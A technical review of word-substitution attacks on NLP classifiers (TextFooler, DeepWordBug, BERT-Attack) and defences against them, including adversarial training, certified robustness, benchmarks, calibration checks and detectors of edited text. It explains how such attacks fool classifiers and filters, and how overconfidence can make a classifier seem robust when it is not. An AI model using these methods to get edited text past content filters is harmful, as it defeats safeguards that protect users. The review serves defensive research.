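Training on misspellings helped a little against synonym attacks. Training on TextFooler's examples helped much more, including against PWWS, which finds its words differently. Misspellings still helped less when four times as many examples were generated. In the classifier's internal representations, the misspelt texts were bunched together, while TextFooler's were spread more widely along the border between the categories. By the break-even formula given earlier, training on TextFooler's examples becomes worthwhile against that attack once attackers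 send about 8% of the tweets, or about 21% of the short film reviews.

Dyrmishi and colleagues read the result as a comparison of unrealistic with realistic examples. They count TextFooler as realistic because, they say, synonym attacks satisfy all four of Morris and colleagues' constraints. But Morris and colleagues listed those constraints as the aim of such attacks and then showed how often the attacks fail to meet them. The label "realistic" looks odd in one of the illustrations, where DeepWordBug turns "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy", which anyone can read, while TextFooler produces "faintly executed comedy", which means something else. The experiment is better evidence that a classifier learns to resist the kind of edit it trains on. Realism may matter less than similarity to the attack the classifier will face. In the same paper, training on impossible examples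 made a detector of malicious network traffic fully resistant to a realistic attack, because the examples and the attack altered the data in nearly the same direction.

Hauser and colleagues train a classifier without running an attack. They use gradients to find the influential words in each training text, up to 40% of the total, and replace each with a random word whose embedding has a similarity above 0.5 to the original's, favouring less similar words. They then train the classifier on both versions. Many of the altered texts must be nonsense, and the researchers themselves doubt whether texts with so many random changes are still valid inputs. But the method needs no search, and training on news items took five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for a method that generates attacks during training.

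Their second step happens when the classifier is in use. The system makes eight copies of the incoming text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each (except very common ones), and adds up the classifier's scores over the copies. A carefully chosen word such as "neatest" will often be replaced, and the classifier has already learned to cope with random replacements.

| Defence | News: clean accuracy (%) | News: TextFooler success (%) | Yelp: clean accuracy (%) | Yelp: TextFooler success (%) |
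|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 85.0 | 97.3 | 90.5 |
| Attacks generated during training | 92.8 | 34.5 | 95.9 | 59.5 |
| Random swaps in training | 94.8 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 29.8 |
| Random swaps in training and use | 93.8 | 3.9 | 96.6 | 4.4 |

Random swaps alone beat the more compute-intensive method on Yelp, although the researchers had stopped that method early there for lack of computing time. The attacks' word choices help explain why such a crude method works. In the news data, the typical word that TextFooler removed had occurred 736 times in training, compared with 18 times for the typical word it inserted. Much of its success came from words that were rare in BERT's training data for this task, and random replacement exposes the classifier to such words.

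The figures of 3.9% and 4.4% need more caution. Hauser and colleagues attacked the classifier without the eight copies, then counted how many of the finished adversarial examples still worked with the copies switched on. A real attacker would query the whole system. Testing on finished examples can mislead badly, as Yoo and Qi found with their retrained BERT. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this gap and expect the random answers to hamper an attacker's search, but they did not test it. An attacker could average out much of the randomness by sending each candidate several times.

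## Mathematical guarantees against synonym substitution

Testing a defence only by attacking it leaves some doubt, because a better search may find an edit that the last one missed. Several groups have therefore tried to prove that no permitted synonym swap can change a classifier's answer. They call such a proof a certificate.

### Too many versions to test

If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight possible substitutes, each position has nine options including the original, and the sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. A computer that classified a million versions a second would need about 385,000 years to try them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) puts the median IMDb review at 10³¹ versions under its substitution rules, and the largest at 10²⁷¹. TextFooler makes about a thousand queries per review. One successful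 query shows that the classifier is vulnerable, but if they all fail, almost every version remains untested.

Attacks can miss many errors even when there are far fewer versions to search. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) limited the number of edits so that they could test every combination. Their typos replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, and three typos gave at most 1.4 million versions of a sentence. They compared this exhaustive check with HotFlip, a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose its edits. The table shows a small convolutional network's percentage accuracy on short film reviews with up to three typos.

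| Training | No attack | HotFlip | Every version tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial training with HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Training for certification | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

For about half of the reviews, some set of typos that HotFlip did not find would have fooled the adversarially trained classifier, even though adversarial training looks best when HotFlip is the only test. One edit that HotFlip missed in these experiments changed "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which flipped the prediction from negative to positive.

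The gap was much smaller for synonyms, where three swaps gave at most 5,136 versions of a text. The adversarially trained network scored 76.8% against HotFlip and 74.6% when every version was tested. Training for certification raised accuracy on that exhaustive test only to 76.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 81.7%. By the break-even formula given earlier, the extra protection would be worthwhile only if attackers sent more than 63% of the texts. Certification is more useful when there are too many possible edits to test them all.

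### What a certificate proves

Let A(w) be the list of words that may replace w, including w itself, and let S(x) contain every text that results from choosing one word from each list. A certificate for a text x with correct label y proves that

f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x).

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts x for which researchers can prove that the classifier correctly labels every text in S(x), the set of texts that the allowed synonym substitutions can produce from x. This set includes x itself, so the classifier must also label the original correctly.

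The methods below usually prove robustness over a larger set that contains S(x) and is easier to handle, so a proof can fail even when S(x) contains no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under the worst permitted edits, and accuracy under any attack that keeps to the same synonym lists is an upper bound.

The easiest way to get a guarantee would be to give all synonyms the same embedding, much as Jones and colleagues gave all typos of a word the same label. But this would also merge words that a useful classifier has to keep apart. When Jia and colleagues grouped each word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, 19,122 of 50,000 words fell into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The proof therefore has to cover synonyms with different embeddings.

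### Interval bound propagation

Jia et al. and Huang et al. both adapted interval bound propagation, a method from image recognition. The method tracks a range of values through the network rather than a single text, and the range is wide enough to include every permitted text.

Jia and colleagues' version first finds, for each number in a word's embedding, the smallest and largest value among the word and its permitted substitutes. These ranges form a box that contains all the permitted embeddings, along with many points that belong to no word. The method then calculates the range of every value in the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted swap can change the answer.

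For a linear layer, suppose that the output is a · z + b and that each input z_j lies between l_j and u_j. The output then lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

μ = a · (l + u)/2 + b and r = |a| · (u − l)/2.

Here |a| means that every weight counts as positive. The following invented example uses the two-word review "great film" and embeddings of two numbers.

| Word | First number | Second number |
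|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 1 |
| superb | 4 | 3 |
| fine | 2 | 1 |
| film | 1 | 1 |
| movie | 0 | 0 |

"Superb" and "fine" may replace "great", and "movie" may replace "film". The classifier adds up the two embeddings and computes

score = 2 × (first number) − (second number) + 1.

It calls the review favourable if the score is above zero. "Great film" adds up to (4, 2) and scores 7.

The box for "great" runs from 2 to 4 in the first number and from 1 to 3 in the second. The box for "film" runs from 0 to 1 in both. Their sum runs from 2 to 5 in the first number and from 1 to 4 in the second, so μ = 2 × 3.5 − 2.5 + 1 = 5.5 and r = 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 4.5. The score must therefore lie between μ − r = 1 and μ + r = 10. Since the lower end is above zero, this single calculation proves that all six versions of the review are classified as favourable.

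The lowest actual score for any version is 4, for "fine movie". The method gives 1 because the box includes combinations such as the first number of "fine" with the second number of "superb". If the constant in the formula were −1 instead of +1, the range would start at −1 and the method would not give a certificate, even though the lowest actual score would be 2.

In a linear classifier, one could pick the worst substitute for each word separately, so boxes would be unnecessary. Deeper networks combine words in ways that rule this out, but ranges remain easy to calculate. Many networks replace negative values with zero at some step, and applying that step to both ends of a range gives the new range. LSTMs also multiply values together, and the smallest and largest possible products are always among the four products of the ranges' end points. Jia and colleagues worked out such rules for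 LSTMs and for attention, in which a network weighs words against one another.

Huang and colleagues needed a different starting shape because they allowed only a few swaps per text, and a box around every word would also contain texts in which all the words had changed. They took the original text and every text with a single swap, then multiplied each swapped text's difference from the original by the number of swaps allowed. The region between the resulting points, called a simplex, contains every permitted text but is much smaller than the boxes. From the first layer on, their method also uses ranges.

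### Training a classifier that can be certified

Ordinary classifiers almost never earn a certificate this way, because the ranges become too wide. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep them narrow. Their training minimises

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the worst loss),

where κ sets the weight of the second part. They began with tiny boxes and enlarged them during training; starting with full-sized boxes cost 5 points of certified accuracy. They also let the network adjust the word embeddings before drawing the boxes, so that substitutes could move closer together. Without this step, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2%.

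The table shows results, in per cent, for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDb reviews. The genetic attack is the one by Alzantot and colleagues, restricted to the same lists as the certificates.

| Training | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| For certification | 75.0 | 74.2 |

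For the last network, the true figure lies between 74.2% and 75.0%, so even a perfect attack could gain less than one point. For the network trained on random copies, it could lie between 0.3% and 35.2%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. However, each round of training took two to four times as long as usual.

Synonym attacks are hard to prevent because many small changes can add up, but the certified network rarely failed this way. The genetic attack either changed the network's prediction by replacing a couple of words or failed. Most of the network's errors under attack were on reviews it had classified with low confidence before the attack.

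The certified network's clean accuracy was 81%, compared with 89% for the ordinary network. By the break-even formula, the certified network makes fewer total errors once about 11% of reviews come from attackers using the genetic attack. It classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, which is below the ordinary network's accuracy on new reviews, and making it larger did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

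Depth is a harder problem, because each layer adds slack to the ranges and the next layer enlarges it. If every layer only doubled the width, the twelve layers of BERT-base would make the ranges about 4,000 times wider. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no figure for interval bounds on BERT because the bounds became too loose to use. Huang and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty and used only shallow networks.

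### Voting over randomly altered copies

Another method, randomised smoothing, treats the classifier as a closed box, so the network's depth does not matter. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one and returns the most frequent label. Hauser and colleagues use eight random copies in a similar way, but without a proof of robustness.

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a pool of up to 100 similar words. It makes copies of a text by replacing every word with a random member of its pool, which may be the word itself, and the classifier votes on a label for each copy. Suppose an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", and the two words' pools share 95 of their 100 words. In 95% of cases, a word drawn from one pool could equally have come from the other. The swap can therefore change each label's share of the votes by at most 5 percentage points.

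When the attacker changes several words, these overlaps multiply. Let o_i be the smallest overlap between the pool of word i and the pool of any of its synonyms. Then no set of swaps can change a label's share by more than

D = 1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_L,

where L is the number of words. At worst, an attack takes D from the correct label and gives D to the runner-up. The answer is therefore safe if

(share of correct label) − (share of runner-up) > 2D.

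Nobody can classify all the possible copies, so Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 and made an allowance for chance. With n copies, k labels and a tolerated error rate of α, the allowance is

2 × √[(ln(1/α) + ln k) / (2n)].

They set α at 1%, which makes the allowance 0.046 for two labels. Suppose that only two words in a review have pools that differ from those of their synonyms, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. Then D = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. If the classifier labels 4,200 of the 5,000 copies favourable, the shares are 0.84 and 0.16 and the margin is 0.68. Subtracting 2D and the allowance leaves 0.68 − 0.29 − 0.046 = 0.344, which is above zero, so the procedure certifies the review. Unlike a certificate from interval bounds, this one can be wrong, but the procedure has at most a 1% chance of certifying a text whose true margin is too small.

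Long texts can make D too large for a guarantee. The margin can't exceed 1, so D has to stay below 0.5. With 100 replaceable words and an overlap of 0.99 for each, D is 0.63, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. SAFER largely avoids this problem by how it builds the pools. It follows chains of synonyms from word to word, and if a chain leads to no more than 100 words in all, each of them gets the whole group as its pool, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. Only words in larger groups add to D.

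Bigger pools therefore make certificates easier to obtain, but they also blur differences in meaning. The table shows this for a convolutional network on IMDb reviews.

| Maximum pool size | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 50 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 250 | 84.8 | 80.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

With pools of 100 words, SAFER certified slightly more reviews than the interval methods of Jia and colleagues (79.7%) and Huang and colleagues (78.7%), which Ye and colleagues reran on the same kind of network. With BERT, which the interval methods could not handle, SAFER's certified accuracy rose to 87.35%. TextFooler's attack cut an unprotected BERT's accuracy on the reviews from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, which had five labels, SAFER's network certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% and 12.4% for the interval methods.

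Chains of synonyms reduce accuracy on unedited text by an amount that depends on the setting. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* argues that the chains connect many unrelated words, and reports that SAFER's accuracy on unedited text had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some robustness. The paper's method, CISS, adds random noise to the numerical representation of a text instead of swapping words. It reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDb reviews and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, about seven percentage points higher than the next best method on each.

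RanMASK, introduced by Zeng and colleagues in 2021, hides random words in copies of a text instead of replacing them. If each copy of a 100-word text shows only ten words, changing one word can affect at most 10% of the copies, whatever the new word is. If 75% of the copies support the correct label and 25% support the other, then by the simplest form of the argument, no two substitutions can change the predicted label. The guarantee holds even if the attacker doesn't choose from a known list of substitutes, but it covers only a few changed words, and some of those changes may alter the meaning.

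### Inserted, deleted and reordered words

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended the voting method beyond substitution to insertion, deletion and changes of word order. Insertion is awkward because one extra word near the beginning shifts all the later ones, so comparing the texts position by position shows differences almost everywhere. Text-CRS keeps the embeddings and their positions in separate tables, so it can store an inserted word at the end of the first table and record its real place in the second. Most of the embeddings then stay the same.

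Each kind of edit gets its own kind of random alteration. For substitution, close synonyms are more likely than distant ones, so that "excellent" replaces "good" more often than "admirable" does. For deletion, the system blanks out random embeddings, and for insertion it shuffles the words and adds noise to all the embeddings. For reordering, it shuffles words within random groups of λ words. The answer then stays the same as long as the distances by which words have moved add up to no more than

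λ × (p_A − p_B),

where p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's share of the votes and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's. With groups of 20 words and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 16 positions. Swapping two neighbouring words moves each by one position, so the certificate covers eight such swaps.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% over five attacks, using LSTMs and BERT on news items, Amazon reviews and film reviews. These attacks include a much wider range of edits than SAFER covers, but each certificate still holds only up to a limit on how far the text changes.

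### Growth bounds

The most recent of these methods limits how quickly a network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix M, in which M_ij is at least as large as the rate at which output i can change with input j, anywhere in the range of permitted inputs. If an edit changes input j by δ_j, then output i changes by at most

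Σ_j M_ij × |δ_j|.

In the "great film" example, the two rates are 2 and 1. Replacing "great" with "superb" changes its numbers by 1 and 2, so the bound allows the score to change by up to 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Replacing "film" with "movie" allows a further 3. The original score was 7, so the bound guarantees only that the score will not fall below 0, and the review narrowly misses a certificate. Interval bounds gave a minimum of 1. The growth bound is looser here because it does not account for the direction of each change. "Superb" raises both numbers, and the two effects on the score cancel out.

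Bouri and Saoud add the sum of M's entries to the training loss, which tends to make the network less sensitive to its inputs. They derived M for convolutional networks, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of network that reads text in sequence. A round of training took 25 seconds for an LSTM that reads in both directions, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds. The method also preserved clean accuracy. On IMDb reviews, the convolutional network reached 90.2%, slightly above the 89.7% from ordinary training.

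Bouri and Saoud say their method achieves a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3% on IMDb reviews, 16.7 points more than interval bounds. But their results table gives 84.3% as the LSTM's accuracy under one attack, PSO, and the same network scored 76.8% under another, PWWS. They do not report for how many reviews the growth bound is small enough to prove anything, so their results can't be compared with the certified accuracies of Jia and colleagues or Ye and colleagues.

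For some of their networks, the bound could not certify a whole text without further work. In the LSTM experiments, it covers only the last reading step in each direction. Swapping an earlier word also changes the state carried into that step, and the bound does not limit the size of that change. In the BERT experiments, M applies only to the layers after BERT, which supplies the embeddings. Swapping one word can change BERT's embeddings for the whole sentence by an unknown amount.

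These networks did well as ordinary defences. With the growth bound, the BERT-based classifier had 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 84.4% for Text-CRS and 10.3% without a defence. S4 gained less, reaching 52.6%. These figures need the same checks as those of any uncertified defence.

In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a limit on curvature, meaning how quickly the rates of change themselves can change. If T_ijk is the limit for output i and inputs j and k, their bound on the change in output i is

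Σ_j M_ij × |δ_j| + ½ Σ_jk T_ijk × |δ_j| × |δ_k|.

The resulting guarantee is weaker as written, although they describe it as tighter. The first term alone limits the change, because M covers every point in the permitted range, and the second term can only make the limit larger. A bound with curvature could be tighter if its first term used the rates of change at the original text instead of their maximum. Penalising curvature may still help in training, which experiments could test.

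Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, 23.4 points above the earlier growth-bound method. This is again accuracy under the PSO attack. It can exceed the network's clean accuracy of 63.3% because it counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. The next table shows after-attack accuracy on all texts, calculated by multiplying their results by clean accuracy. All figures are percentages.

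| Network and texts | Growth bound: clean | Growth bound: after PSO | With curvature: clean | With curvature: after PSO, as reported | With curvature: after PSO, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDb | 90.2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| LSTM, IMDb | 89.6 | 84.3 | 88.4 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | 72.8 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| LSTM, Yahoo | 73.0 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

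The figures for the earlier method are the same as in the 2025 paper, which describes its test texts as a random sample and does not mention leaving out those the classifier got wrong. If the sample included them, the curvature penalty made the classifier less accurate both before and after the attack in all four cases. Bouri and colleagues would have to measure both methods in the same way to settle this.

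### What the lists leave out

A certificate holds only for the substitutes on a list that researchers choose. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight neighbours per word and used a language model to remove those that did not fit the sentence. Ye and colleagues allowed every word above a similarity threshold. Jia and colleagues' method certified 74.2% of IMDb reviews in their own paper and 79.7% in Ye and colleagues' paper. The lists may not explain the whole gap, because the samples and training runs also differed. Either way, certified accuracies from different papers are not directly comparable. Shortening a list makes certificates easier to obtain without improving the classifier.

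Attackers can use words outside the defender's synonym lists. In a table of defences for BERT, Bouri and Saoud give SAFER an accuracy of only 9.5% under TextFooler on IMDb reviews, compared with the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had certified. If both figures are correct, either TextFooler used words outside SAFER's lists or the test left out SAFER's voting. Bouri and Saoud do not discuss the difference, but they point out that most certified defences make the unrealistic assumption that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms.

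The lists also contain words that are not synonyms, as human readers found when they judged the swaps made by similar attacks. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the genetic attack changed "The creature looked very cheesy" to "The creature seemed supremely dorky". A certificate that covers a bad swap requires the classifier to give the same answer before and after it, which forces an error if the correct label has changed. The lists also omit most of the ways a person would reword a sentence. "I want my money back" and "I would like a refund" mean much the same, but swapping words one at a time does not lead from one to the other. Huang and colleagues explicitly exclude paraphrases from their guarantee, and the insertions and deletions in Text-CRS cover only small departures from the original wording.

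Researchers calculate certified accuracy on texts whose correct labels they know, but the messages arriving at a deployed filter are unlabelled. For these messages, a certificate proves only that the filter would give the same answer for every listed variant. A spam message that the filter confidently accepts can therefore be certified as easily as a legitimate one.

### Cost and larger models

The loss of clean accuracy ranged from about 3 points in Huang and colleagues' synonym test to 8 in Jia and colleagues' film-review test. SAFER's network did better on film reviews, with 88.1% clean accuracy at its best setting, but it needs much more computing at the time of use. Ye and colleagues classified 5,000 copies of each text to certify it. A mail filter that did this for every message would need 5,000 times as much computing, although it could use fewer copies if it only had to classify messages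 and not certify the results.

None of these papers certifies a large language model. The largest model for which they report certified accuracy is BERT, and interval bounds already fail at that size. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier method, DeepT, that can bound transformers like BERT, but only if they have few, small layers. Voting needs only the classifier's answers, so it has no such restriction and could in principle certify a language model that sorts texts into categories. The model would have to classify thousands of copies of each text and remain accurate with many of the words replaced at random.

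## Comparing defences and detecting false robustness

A developer choosing a defence in 2021 could learn little from comparing published results. SAFER's certificates, for example, covered only the synonyms on its designers' own lists. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) observed that papers used different sources of synonyms for their attacks and set different limits on word changes and queries. Most papers also tried very few attacks, so a defence that looked strong might have worked only against those. The team, which included BERT-Attack's lead author, therefore tested eleven defences under the same rules.

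### Eleven defences under the same rules

The classifiers were BERT models for news topics and IMDb reviews. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which combines misspellings with word swaps. Altered texts had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original on the Universal Sentence Encoder, and each word had at most 50 candidate replacements. Attackers could change up to 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a review. They could query the classifier 50 times per word of text, or about 2,200 times for an average news item and 10,400 for an average review. These limits are generous, and human readers had rejected many of the swaps TextFooler made under similar limits, so some of the recorded successes probably changed the meaning.

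Defenders could not use the attackers' synonym lists and had to build their own from different embeddings. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defenders' lists also appeared in the attackers'.

Two of the defences add adversarial examples to the training data, and one of these, MixADA, also trains on blends of examples. DNE and ASCC train on the whole region that a word's synonyms span in the embedding space. SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text. The other five defences don't look for replacement words at all. During training, they shift the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss fastest and teach the classifier to give the right answer there too. If δ is the shift so far and g the gradient of the loss, the next shift is

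δ + α × g / ‖g‖,

where α is the length of a step. If the result is longer than a limit ε, the method shortens it to ε. The shifted embeddings seldom belong to any real word, but finding them takes a few passes through the network instead of hundreds of queries.

FreeLB, one of these methods, normally limits perturbations to a very small ε, such as 0.01. Li and colleagues removed this limit, increased the number of steps to 30 for news items and 10 for reviews, and called the result FreeLB++. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

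| Defence | News: no attack | News: TextFooler | News: BERT-Attack | IMDb: no attack | IMDb: TextFooler | IMDb: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Added adversarial examples | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
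| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ did best against TextFooler and TextBugger on both news items and IMDb reviews. It also improved clean accuracy slightly, so it would be worth using however rare attacks are. Against BERT-Attack, though, six other defences did better than FreeLB++ on news items, RanMASK by nearly 8 points. On IMDb reviews, FreeLB++ led SAFER against the same attack by only 1.4 points, which could be chance in a sample of 1,000 texts.

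FreeLB++, the best-performing defence, was the researchers' own method. Part of its lead comes from loosening the limit on the size of shifts in training, which would have helped its rival PGD-K just as much. In a separate test on news items, this change raised PGD-K's accuracy under TextFooler from 21.8% to 45.2%, almost the same as FreeLB's 45.8% with the same change. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for large shifts in training than for FreeLB++ in particular. Even with the best defence, TextFooler succeeded on 46% of the news items that the classifier had got right.

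Li and colleagues also measured how much a defender gains from knowing the attacker's synonyms. When the defences used the attacker's list, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6% and DNE's from 28.7% to 44.9%. Papers that used the same list for attack and defence had therefore overstated how well those defences worked.

### How voting misleads an attack

SAFER and RanMASK classify altered copies of a text, and can combine the results by averaging the classifier's scores or by voting, which reports the share of copies assigned each label. Under the TextFooler attack, SAFER's accuracy on news items was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting. Clean accuracy was the same with both.

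Suppose a swap lowers the probability of "sports" from 0.97 to 0.90 in each of 100 copies. Averaging the probabilities would reveal the fall of 0.07 to the attacker, but the vote stays at 100% because every copy still votes for "sports". TextFooler and similar attacks keep a swap only if it lowers the score, so they leave this word unchanged even though the swap brought every copy closer to the wrong answer.

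Li and colleagues used averaging in the main comparison and recommend it for future tests. Voting may well hinder an attacker in practice, but the 78.6% partly reflects TextFooler's weakness against voting. An attack that needs only the final label, or that searches on another model, could do better.

### Why extreme confidence stalls the search

A single classifier that is almost certain of every answer can mislead an attack in much the same way. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced this effect without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

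A neural classifier first computes a score, called a logit, for each label and then converts the scores to probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number T, called the temperature, changes how confident the probabilities look. With two labels, the probability of the correct one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where g is its score minus the other label's. A low temperature pushes p towards 0 or 1, and a high one pushes it towards 0.5. The label depends only on whether g is above zero, so no positive temperature can change it.

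The next table again uses the invented review "A dull plot and a wooden cast", along with invented gaps. TextFooler edits the review to try to change the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.

| Version of the review | Gap g | Probability of "negative", T = 1 | Probability of "negative", T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1 |
| "boring" for "dull" | 2.8 | 0.943 | 1 |
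| "drab" for "dull" | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1 |
| "drab" for "dull" and "stiff" for "wooden" | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.00005 |

At the ordinary temperature, the attack can detect that "drab" lowers the probability more than "boring" does. At 0.05, the computer rounds the first three probabilities to exactly 1, so the attack has no basis for choosing between the two words. It can't rank the words in the text either, because deleting any one of them appears to change nothing. The last version still fools the classifier, but the attack could find it only by luck.

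An attacker or tester who has the scores can undo this by rescaling them with a different temperature, running the attack on the rescaled scores, and then giving the altered texts to the original classifier. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature in two ways. The first was calibration, which means finding the temperature at which the probabilities best fit the correct labels of some ordinary texts. The second, which is slower, was to try different temperatures and keep the one at which the attack did most damage.

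They tested this on DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT, using short reviews of films. The table shows percentage accuracy under attack before and after calibration.

| Classifier | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | DeepWordBug: before | DeepWordBug: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8 | | 20.1 | |
| Ordinary, with confidence raised by temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 21.6 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
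| PGD with normalised gradients | 58.0 | 17.7 | 67.0 | 25.7 |
| ASCC with normalised gradients | 54.3 | 15.1 | 67.4 | 26.8 |

Raising the ordinary classifier's confidence seemed to triple its robustness to TextFooler, but calibration removed the whole gain. The other rows show that developers can create the same false robustness by accident. A classifier trained with DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training from image research, gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.97%. Raina and colleagues traced this to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding that step to other training methods made their classifiers overconfident too.

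The effect also depends on the attack. Under BAE, accuracy differed much less between the ordinary classifier (31.4%) and the overconfident one (37.7%). Very low confidence could also hinder an attack, and calibration didn't always correct this. In one case, an underconfident classifier had 32.2% accuracy under DeepWordBug before calibration and 31.5% after it, but the slower method reduced its accuracy to 22.0%.

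An outsider who receives only probabilities rounded to 1 can't recover the scores, so extreme confidence may still hinder their attack. But developers always have their own classifier's scores and can calibrate it before a test with little effort. Without that check, a high after-attack accuracy may only mean that extreme confidence disrupted the attack's search. The 2021 benchmark doesn't include this check, and Raina and colleagues tested ordinary FreeLB but not FreeLB++. Nothing in the benchmark suggests that FreeLB++ owes its lead to overconfidence, but calibrating it would show whether it does.

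Raising the temperature during training can also bring a smaller but real gain. At a temperature of 200, the probabilities lie close together, so the network has to push the scores much further apart to reduce its loss, which leaves an attack a larger gap to close. After calibration, this training raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 87.6%. By the break-even formula given earlier, the change raises overall accuracy once attackers send more than about 11% of the texts if they use TextFooler, or about 7% if they use DeepWordBug.

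### Detecting edited texts

Instead of making the classifier more robust, a developer can leave it alone and try to recognise edited texts when they arrive. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the idea that adversarial examples lie close to the border between categories, where small changes have large effects. Their detector picks the 20 words with the largest gradients and hides them one at a time. If e is the embedding of the whole text and e_k its embedding with word k hidden, the sensitivity to that word is

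s_k = 1 − cos(e, e_k).

The average was 0.028 for adversarial examples and 0.014 for ordinary texts. A small LSTM then takes the sensitivity and importance of each word, in order, as input and classifies the text as altered or unaltered.

Tuck and Verma tested the detector on RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers with three datasets. It was right on 86% to 92% of texts when the attack was TextFooler, 90% to 97% for DeepWordBug and 76% to 87% for BERT-Attack. They summarise this as over 85% accuracy, but five of the 18 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack fell below 85%, all with BERT-Attack.

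Attacks can be much harder to detect when the detector wasn't trained on them. A detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings had an F1 score of only 0.649 against BERT-Attack. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If half the test texts are adversarial, as in the training data, a detector that flags every text scores 0.667. A detector trained on TextFooler's examples scored 0.839 against BERT-Attack.

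False alarms matter more in a real filter, where attacks are rarer. If 1% of messages are attacks and the detector correctly classifies 90% of both attacks and ordinary messages, only one in twelve flagged messages is an attack. The extended version of the paper, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), tests another way of ranking words. With it, the detector caught 92% of the news items altered by TextFooler, but the reported precision implies that it also flagged about 27% of the unaltered ones.

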